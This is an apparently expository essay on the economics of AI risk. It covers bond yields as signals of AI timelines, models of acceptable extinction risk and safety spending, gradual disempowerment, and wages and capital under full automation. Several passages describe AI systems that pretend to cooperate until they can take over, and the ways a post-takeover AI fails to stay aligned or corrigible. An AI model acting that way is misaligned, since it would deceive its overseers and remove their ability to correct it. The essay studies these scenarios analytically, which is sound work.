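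The second explanation is very hard to believe. It implies that investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme event fell by 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.9% or higher. Investors would therefore have seen a nearly 60% chance of extinction or unlimited plenty within 30 years before most of them had used a chatbot.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether a change in the risk of extinction could be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in that risk should not affect their relative price. Their relative price did change for long-term bonds, so something else must have contributed.

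Other economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall while growth expectations rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to almost zero. In such a model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while people who rely on safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more. But in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had argued that a race to own AI wealth would raise interest rates before the technology arrived. Maresca can get either result from reasonable assumptions, which is a strong reason not to treat the level of rates as a forecast.

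Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the model releases. The response of yields may also depend on the kind of model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones.

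### Can anyone profit from predicting extinction?

Investors have clearly thought about AI and growth. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, argues that AI could lower interest rates for some years because people save more in uncertain times and the government's finances may improve. In February 2026, share prices fell after an essay about AI destroying office jobs spread widely online, and some observers blamed the essay. These examples show interest in AI's economic effects, but they don't show that traders have studied whether people could control AI.

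Bond traders may also share economists' doubts about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, although the answers depended on how the questions were worded. If traders learned their view of AI from economists, low interest rates are not independent evidence that economists are right.

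The efficient market hypothesis assumes that people who know better can profit from mistaken prices, and Chow and colleagues say that people who expect transformative AI soon can do so. They can borrow now, or bet that real rates will rise. For instance, if the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rises from 2.75% to 3.75%, the bond loses about a quarter of its value, and a trader who has bet against it profits.

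This works well for someone who expects a boom. Someone who expects extinction, however, profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. That could happen if AI systems caused a series of growing disasters. But safety researchers worry most about a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. In that case, bond prices might not move until it was too late for anyone to collect, so investors would have the least incentive to correct the market.

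Borrowing to enjoy life now is not much better. A person who sees a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years should be willing to pay about 0.75 percentage points more interest than someone who sees none. Most households already pay more than that above the government's rate, so she would gain nothing by taking out a loan. This largely answers Cowen's complaint that worried people do not bet on their beliefs. Many of them have also staked their careers on those beliefs, and Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars because they expect another industrial revolution.

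Even if every trader were well informed, low interest rates would not show whether transformative AI is safe. Suppose one group of investors thinks such AI has a 5% chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of killing everyone. A second group puts those chances at 50% and 5%. Both groups see a 2.5% chance of extinction, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate. If the second group also expected as little extra growth as the economists in the 2026 survey did, its interest rate would still be only slightly higher. The first group's rate is low because it doubts that transformative AI will arrive soon, while the second group's is low because it thinks such AI would probably be safe and add little to growth. Safety researchers could accept the first group's view of the timing and still think AI will be extremely dangerous once it arrives.

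The equation also leaves out the possibility that people lose power without dying. It includes only consumption and survival, so interest rates could be the same whether people govern themselves or live comfortably under AI systems that make every decision.

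## Putting extinction into growth models

Interest rates can at best reveal what investors expect from AI. A few economists have instead added a chance of extinction to ordinary growth models to ask what a society should do if it already knows the odds. Because the probability of extinction is an input to these models, economists can use them to work out how much risk is too much, but not to estimate how likely extinction is.

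### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, asks how high a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He imagines that it can switch on an AI that raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone at the start.

Jones first puts wealth and survival on the same scale. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. Each year is therefore worth roughly six times average yearly consumption, which he puts at $40,000. So he gives a year of life at today's consumption a value of 6 and being dead a 0, on a scale where 1% more consumption adds 0.01.

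The answer then depends mostly on θ, the number in the interest-rate formula that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. The higher θ is, the less a year of life improves as people get richer.

| Consumption, compared with today | Value of a year if θ = 1 | If θ = 2 | If θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

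With θ = 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year only a sixth better than it is now, while death would take away all of it. The highest acceptable risk follows in a few steps:

1. If c is consumption relative to today, a year is worth 7 − 1/c.
2. Later years count for less. Jones discounts them by 1% a year for impatience (after allowing for births) and by another 1% because people die of ordinary causes. A value of 7 every year, forever, is then worth 7/0.02 = 350.
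3. The part to subtract, 1/c, shrinks as consumption grows, so its total is 1/(0.02 + g), where g is the growth rate. This is 25 with 2% growth and 8.3 with 10%.
4. The future is therefore worth 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it, if everyone survives.
5. If the risk of extinction is δ, going ahead pays as long as (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

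The cutoff is about 35% when θ is just above 1, and only 1.9% when θ is 3. Jones also considers a singularity in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. When θ is 2, this raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. When θ is 1 or less, the society should accept any risk short of certain annihilation, which Jones finds unappealing. Most estimates of θ based on people's actual choices are above 1, so the lower cutoffs deserve more weight.

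By this reasoning, economists who expect little growth from AI should be especially cautious, because they see less to gain. In the 2026 survey, economists' median forecasts for the late 2040s were 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% after rapid AI progress. With these forecasts and θ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.2%. An economist who doubts that AI will transform the economy therefore can't use its economic benefits to justify a risk of several per cent.

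People may also disagree about the gamble because their incomes differ. In a simpler version of the model, each year the AI runs adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The society should switch it off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With θ = 2, an average American would run it for 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%. Someone with half as much to spend would run it for about 11 years, and someone with twice as much would never switch it on. If the risk were 2% a year, the average American would not switch it on either.

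### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the example with θ = 2, the future with AI is then worth 458 instead of 341.7, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
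|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Extra years of life don't diminish in value the way extra consumption does. To an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad, so a large enough cut in one risk can offset an increase in the other.

This result is awkward for safety researchers because someone could share all their fears and still favour building the AI. The median estimate among the concerned specialists in the adversarial collaboration was a 20% risk. That is too high for a society that would gain only wealth, but acceptable to one that would also gain a second century of life.

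The argument works only if the cures require the dangerous AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones asks whether developers should concentrate on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. If narrow systems could safely provide most of the extra years of life, the more dangerous AI would offer little beyond faster growth, and the cutoff would fall back towards 5%.

### Going slowly in order to learn

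In Jones's model, society chooses between building the AI now and never building it. He notes that it might do better to wait until the risk is lower, and his assumptions can be used to calculate how much lower it would have to be. Suppose the AI would halve the death rate, θ is 2 and the risk today is 20%. Building the AI now is then much better than never building it, but a ten-year delay is better still if it brings the risk below about 17%. People whom the AI could have saved would die during the delay, but a modest reduction in risk is enough to outweigh those deaths.

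Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones's summary, they show that delaying a technology with large benefits and harms can be best if the harms are irreversible. The delay gives people time to learn whether the technology is dangerous before they depend on it.

An invented example shows why irreversibility matters. A new technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 100. Otherwise it causes a loss of 150 that nobody can undo. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 on average. A few years of small trials would reduce the benefits by a tenth, to 90, but show whether the technology is safe, so people would adopt it only if it was. That is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average, which is better. If people could instead withdraw a harmful technology early and limit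 the loss to 20, adopting it at once would be worth 88, more than running the trials first.

For AI, the weak point is the assumption that small trials reveal the danger. They would reveal an AI that makes bad loans or gives wrong diagnoses, but they might miss one that only pretends to cooperate. In that case, a slow start would help only if researchers used the time to find better tests.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Faster growth may then be best, because it would get humanity through the dangerous period sooner. This works only if people are still in charge when they become rich enough to pay for safety, which safety researchers doubt.

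The benefits may also arrive later than the danger. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the few tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth, as in the bottleneck models, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking just one link in the chain. AI that is superhuman only at programming might add little to output and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If society took the one-off risk today but growth rose to 10% only after 20 years, the 4.9% cutoff in the main example would fall to about 2.3%.

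### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 of pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they give up $10 million in total and save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

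At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP, largely because people limited their activity to avoid a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. He admits that the analogy has many limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

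The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which spending may not be able to do. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. These numbers are guesses, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

Jones concludes that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. He then ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2% and a wide range for the other inputs. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the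 risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

However, the 15.8% doesn't fit Jones's own value of life. Spending that share for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and remove a third of the risk, but removing all of it would be worth only $100,000. This is probably because his formula includes ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but appears to count only one year of it as a cost.

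Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table shows the difference, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged.

| Risk over ten years, without spending | Best share of GDP a year, according to Jones | Best share if all ten years count as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |
| 20% | – | 23.2% |

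With a 1% risk, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2.4%. Jones's headline figure is still defensible for someone who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 10% and expects the danger within ten years, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% would have to believe that spending reduces it more effectively than he assumes. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that even a 1% probability justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful", but this apparently doesn't hold under his own assumption about effectiveness.

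That assumption may well be too pessimistic for the first few billion dollars, because a field with little money has probably not yet used up its cheapest opportunities. In the August 2025 slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, which is a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $280 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, such as from 1% to 0.997%. His formula predicts less than half that reduction, but a research programme only three times as effective as the formula predicts would be worth the money, even without counting anyone outside the United States.

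Actual spending has been far smaller. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite estimates of around $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment worldwide in 2022. Both have surely risen since, but even a hundredfold increase in spending would bring it to only $5 billion, a twentieth of Jones's $100 billion.

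More money would not necessarily make AI safer. In a forum discussion titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of a thousand), one commenter worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. People who try to reduce the risk already accuse one another of making it worse. In Jones's formula, however, spending can only lower the risk. If a grant for safety research also helped a company build stronger models sooner, the right amount to spend on such grants could be zero even when the danger was great.

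### Growiec and Prettner's futures after a takeover

Growiec (SGH Warsaw School of Economics) and Prettner (Vienna University of Economics and Business) include the takeover itself in their model. They define transformative AI more strictly than most, as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec's earlier work divides production into physical action ("hardware") and the instructions that guide it ("software"), whereas most economists divide it into capital and labour. Software includes both human thinking and computer programs. Once programs can do all the thinking, output can grow as fast as firms build computers and robots.

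Managing and governing are also thinking tasks. If people kept them, their slowness would hold back everything else, so in this model a growth explosion requires an AI takeover. People choose between staying in charge with growth of 1.75% a year and handing over control for growth of perhaps 20% to 30%. This is a strong assumption, because people might keep a few important decisions and still have fast growth, for example by setting goals once a year and leaving the rest to machines.

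After a takeover, the good outcome requires an AI that shares human goals and remains "corrigible", meaning that people's corrections and new information can still change its goals. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways to fail:

1. The AI doesn't care about people and uses all resources for something else.
2. Its goal leaves out something people need, such as fresh water.
3. Its goal includes something that kills them, such as useful but deadly bacteria.
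4. Rapid growth has side effects that slowly become lethal, and the AI doesn't correct its course.
5. The AI stops working after people have become unable to live without it.

The overall probability of doom combines the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃) and that an aligned AI turns out not to be corrigible (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

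If each chance is 50%, the two terms are 12.5% and 6.25%, so the total is about 19%. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving and each of the other chances is 10%, the total is 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. Growiec and Prettner chose such values to match well-known people's estimates of the total. They knew of no expert estimates for the separate steps, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people.

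The main result is based on θ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover. Under these assumptions, a society that wanted to do its best for people should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. It should accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two limits are closely related because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future.

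The 0.28% cutoff is far stricter than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on being alive. Their published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With θ = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's calculation. Using Jones's value and keeping everything else the same would raise the highest acceptable risk to about 16%. The strict cutoff is therefore poor evidence that society should refuse even small risks, unless American policymakers undervalue life about seventyfold.

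Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what safety is worth depend much less on this choice. With θ = 1 and the other assumptions unchanged, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, it would still be about 80%. Growth explains most of this. If consumption rises by 30% a year, people who give up seven-eighths of it are back at today's level within seven years and keep getting richer after that. But they would have to live on far less than they do now for the first few years, starting at an eighth of today's consumption, so the figure is not a realistic spending target.

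Growiec and Prettner calculate that people should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption a year to remove the whole risk, even for an AI with a 1% chance of being misaligned and a 1% chance of not being corrigible. They compare this with actual spending and call the underinvestment "colossal". Spending on safety is probably too low, but the comparison alone doesn't establish that, because they don't model how much of the risk money could remove. A cure for ageing would also be worth a large part of world income, but that doesn't show how much to spend on another research laboratory.

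They also say that the 10% applies even to someone as unworried as LeCun. But the calculation assumes that a takeover has already happened. They illustrate LeCun's view with a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over, which makes the chance of a takeover 1 in 200. Before AI arrives, someone with that view should be willing to pay far less.

The people who decide whether to deploy transformative AI may accept more risk than the public would. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and company heads, and they think such people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Jones raises a similar possibility about entrepreneurs in his 2025 slides. A company head for whom θ is close to 1 could sincerely consider a one-in-three risk acceptable, while most of the people exposed to it would refuse a 5% risk.

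### Is extinction just many deaths at once?

A common objection to this method is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks to separate people. A worker who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for extra pay assumes that his family, friends and country will survive him, which they would not do in an extinction. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and says that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

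Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason for treating extinction differently from individual deaths. A population can replace individuals who die, but it cannot recover if everyone dies. They suggest that an extra aversion to extinction would work like a change in the discount rate, and they test rates from 0.2% to 5%. This is not very convincing, because a discount rate applies equally to futures with and without AI, while an aversion to extinction should count only against the future in which extinction can happen.

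The value of a statistical life also becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Multiplying $10 million by a 10% risk makes avoiding that risk worth $1 million a person, which is almost 12 years of American GDP per person and more than most people could ever pay. This matters less in Jones's spending model, because each further dollar people give up hurts them more. But the $10 million figure is American. People in poorer countries typically pay much less for safety because they have less money, and it would be perverse to conclude that their extinction matters less.

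Another objection is that Jones's spending calculation ignores people who are not yet born. He leaves them out deliberately, to show that the case for large spending doesn't depend on moral claims about the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the same argument about government spending to prevent catastrophes in general. Including future people normally makes extinction worse and so strengthens the case for safety. In Jones's calculation, it raises the spending figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

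Discounting the future less can either lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting for growth. When Jones reduces the discount on future years by 1.45 percentage points, the highest acceptable risk for a singularity with θ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. With births unchanged and fewer deaths, the future population is much larger, and the calculation adds up the value of all those lives.

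Jones checks this with a world where the same number of people are born every year, so population doesn't grow forever. If AI doubles their lifespan without making each year any better, the total value of their lives doubles, and a society that cares only about the total should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. The high cutoffs therefore don't depend on endless population growth. But many people would see this result as a reason to reject the method, because it accepts a 50% risk that future people will never exist in exchange for the chance that they live to 200.

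### "A tool in people's hands"

All these models also omit part of what worries safety researchers. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of doom, but they assign it a value of zero, the same as extinction. Jones's models, like the interest-rate equation, include only consumption and survival.

In online comments, Growiec calls himself a "self-proclaimed doomer" and supports a pause in the race towards AGI. According to him, most economists don't consider a takeover. He writes that they typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be "normal technology, a tool in people's hands". In his experience, they can imagine slow and gradual effects but no major disruption. He regards Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on growth as a symptom of this attitude and not its cause.

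He also blames the way economists publish. Reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors prefer to play safe, which he says makes publishing on transformative AI "a nightmare". A small change to an established model is much easier to publish, so young economists who need publications have good reason to leave out machines with goals of their own.

This is one man's account, and he has a strong view of the risk. Jones's paper on growth and extinction appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, one of the profession's leading journals, as did Acemoglu and Lensman's, so the subject isn't closed to economists. But Jones and Acemoglu were already famous, and a less established economist might have found it harder to publish on the subject. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones described catastrophic risk as something "we talk less about". An economist who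 assumes that AI is always a tool in effect sets the chance of a takeover to zero, and then no value of life, however high, would justify spending money to prevent one.

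## Whether people keep power when their work is no longer needed

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI remained a tool that people controlled, because firms and governments might no longer need most people's work. Economists are better placed to judge this risk than most other risks from AI, because it depends on wages, ownership and taxes. Their two main replies are that people may keep working as long as computing is scarce, and that people without work could live on capital or public transfers.

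### Why institutions look after people

The fullest statement of the worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
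3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system speeds up drift in the others.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive.

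Most of the argument depends on the second step. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If it also needs human soldiers, it has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has a similar safeguard, since beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out because no one is left to pass them on. If AI systems wrote most of the news and songs and kept many people company, harmful beliefs could spread without that safeguard.

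In this scenario, people could lose power through competition even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions AI makes faster will lose customers to one that does not. As companies with few employees grow rich, they can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to shift more power away from people. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why redistribution may not solve the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend completely on a state that no longer depends on them.

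This mechanism is plausible, but it has no formal model or estimate of its speed. History also shows that a group's power does not always match how much its work is needed. Plantation owners in the American South needed their slaves' labour but gave them no rights. Women in many countries won the vote when few of them had paid jobs, although their unpaid work was essential. Being needed is therefore one of several things that protect people's power, and nobody has yet seen how well the others work without it.

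David Krueger, one of the six authors, had co-written an economic version of the argument five years earlier. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagine companies that run without people. Idealistic founders might first create them in finance or manufacturing, to make these industries more efficient or transparent. Similar companies in mining, oil drilling and forestry might then supply them with raw materials. Once such companies could sustain and expand an economy by themselves, people would have nothing the companies needed and would lose their "trade leverage".

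People could then die from side effects of the machine economy, such as depleted resources or pollution. No single developer would have built this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger, who trace the idea to a 1951 lecture by Turing, do not claim it is likely. The companies would have to do everything themselves, including repairing their own mines and power stations. If one essential job still required people, those people could bargain, but they might be a few thousand technicians whose bargaining power would not help anyone else much.

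### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Economists have a good reason to think people could still find work even if AI were better at everything. Two centuries ago David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is more productive in every industry. Each country should concentrate on the goods in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning those it can make by giving up the least of other goods. By the same logic, people may keep some jobs because the computing power that could do them is worth more elsewhere.

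Suppose a bookkeeper named Nadia can do a shop's accounts in a day. AI could do them better with two hours of computing, but a drug company would pay $100 for each of those hours. Using AI for the accounts therefore costs $200, and the shop will hire Nadia if she charges less than that for the day. Her work frees two hours of computing for drug research, so she is useful even though AI is better than her at both bookkeeping and drug research.

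She can keep her job while her wage falls, because $200 is also the most she can charge. The table uses invented figures, in today's money, to show what happens as chips become plentiful and software improves.

| Situation | Computing needed for the accounts | Price of an hour | Nadia's highest daily wage | Her daily living costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing is scarce | 2 hours | $100 | $200 | $20 |
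| Chips become plentiful | 2 hours | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Software improves too | 0.5 hours | $10 | $5 | $20 |
| AI also makes necessities cheap | 0.5 hours | $10 | $5 | $4 |
| AI instead bids up land and energy | 0.5 hours | $10 | $5 | $40 |

Nadia can find work in every row, but in the third and fifth her wage is too low to live on. Her wage falls below subsistence when the computing that would replace her costs less than what she needs to stay alive. Comparative advantage doesn't keep wages above any minimum level. Cheaper food and housing could make her wage enough to live on, but AI needs land and energy too, and its owners may be able to pay more for them than she can. Kulveit and colleagues call this last outcome absolute disempowerment.

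Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than leaving each other alone, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking what the other side has. This is a problem for the hopeful view, described in Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, that a superintelligence would trade with people, however weak they were, because its own time would still be scarce. Economists sometimes compare people's position to that of ants, since people who want the land under an anthill take it rather than trade for it. Gans therefore used a model in which the strong take from the weak.

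### Wages after AI can do every job

Average wages could behave differently from Nadia's. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that automation advances from simpler tasks to more complex ones. In its model, automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while investment pushes them up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on which proceeds faster.

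In a simple case, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks that only they can do. If that share falls from 60% to 30% while output per worker triples, the average wage rises by half. If output per worker instead grows by only half, the average wage falls by a quarter.

Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI. If the tasks people can do are limited in complexity and AI reaches that limit, wages collapse, and labour's share of income must shrink towards zero if output keeps growing. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In a revised version, they add that resources in fixed supply, such as land, could deepen the fall, while automating productivity growth could raise the returns to workers as well as owners.

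They also suggest, in a passage Nottingham quotes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, that society could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour would remain scarce and wages could keep growing even after AI became able to do everything. Human judges would also help people keep some power, since a state that needs them has to care whether they will enforce its laws.

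Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but reaches an equally stark result about labour's share of income. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and his examples include energy, science and logistics. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is "supplementary", meaning that people value it but the economy can grow without more of it.

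Ricardo's countries can specialise in different goods, but Restrepo argues that people cannot keep any of the bottleneck work to themselves. The number of people is limited while computing grows, so any bottleneck that depended on people alone would hold back the rest of the economy. AI therefore eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Their wages settle at the cost of the computing that would replace them, as Nadia's do. Supplementary jobs that remain entirely human pay even less, because otherwise AI would take those too.

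Output keeps growing with computing while wages level off, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how long this could take. He estimates that the world's computers do about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At 10¹⁷ per brain, eight billion people do about 800,000 times as many calculations as today's computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do the same work, computing would have to double about 20 times before labour's share necessarily fell below half. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 40 years. Ten more doublings would push the share below 0.1%. Nobody knows how much computing AI will need for each job, but if it needs less than a brain, labour's share will fall sooner.

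Restrepo shows that total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. He reasons that a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they always had, so a competitive market must pay them at least as much to stay. This guarantee applies only to total wages, so Nadia could still earn less.

This conflicts less with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse than it seems. Wages may rise steeply while only people can do the last few tasks, then drop when AI learns those too. Restrepo's model includes such drops if software is the bottleneck to automation. For example, a wage could rise fivefold and then collapse to twice its original level, which would still be higher than before AGI.

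Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if something other than labour and computing is scarce. The zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Suppose a hectare near the zone earns $4,000 a year as farmland and $40,000 as the site of a data centre. Residents who own it would become rich, but if they rent it, the owner would evict them. Restrepo answers in a footnote that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". His conclusion that AGI cannot make people collectively worse off therefore depends on people continuing to own the land.

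### Living on capital and transfers

The second reply is that people would not need wages. Output might grow so much that a tiny share of it could support everyone. If annual output per person rose from $20,000 to $2 million, a 2% tax on it would pay everyone $40,000 a year, twice today's average, even if nobody had a job.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, study when it is possible to compensate workers whom AI replaces. In slides from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, they begin with an ideal world in which everyone is fully insured against new technology. A worker in that world would welcome the AI that replaced her, because her policy would pay out. No company sells such insurance, so the state has to compensate workers instead.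 Korinek and Stiglitz find that under plausible conditions it could do so with taxes that do not distort people's behaviour, even if machines came to dominate human labour. A land tax is the classic example, because landlords cannot respond by supplying less land.

Bond and Kremens also favour transfers. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (2023), they work out when all national income would go to the owners of capital, and recommend a tax-funded basic income as the remedy.

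How much redistribution people would need depends on who owns the capital to begin with. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect ownership to become extremely concentrated after full automation. Their essay discusses the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit. They think he was wrong about the past because workers and capital needed each other. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers would remove this check on inequality.

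Many people would start with no wealth. About a quarter of Americans have none or are in debt, and about 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households' main asset is often a house, which does little to produce robots or AI. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares. Trammell and Patel think that if nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country so far is 0.63.

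Small differences in saving would then matter far more. If two families start with equal fortunes and capital earns 5% a year, a family that reinvests 90% of its returns will be 2.6 times as rich after 50 years as one that reinvests 50%. If capital earns 20%, it will be 33 times as rich. The wealthy also have access to better investments, since private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Economists in the 2026 growth survey, however, expected wealth concentration to stay within historical levels even after rapid progress.

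Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality. They admit that it would slow growth and would be hard to enforce because capital can move. If an investor has equal amounts invested in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one in roughly a decade, and at a 100% return, in less than a year. Governments can pressure tax havens today because havens are small. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow all other countries combined, and then threaten any that tried to punish it.

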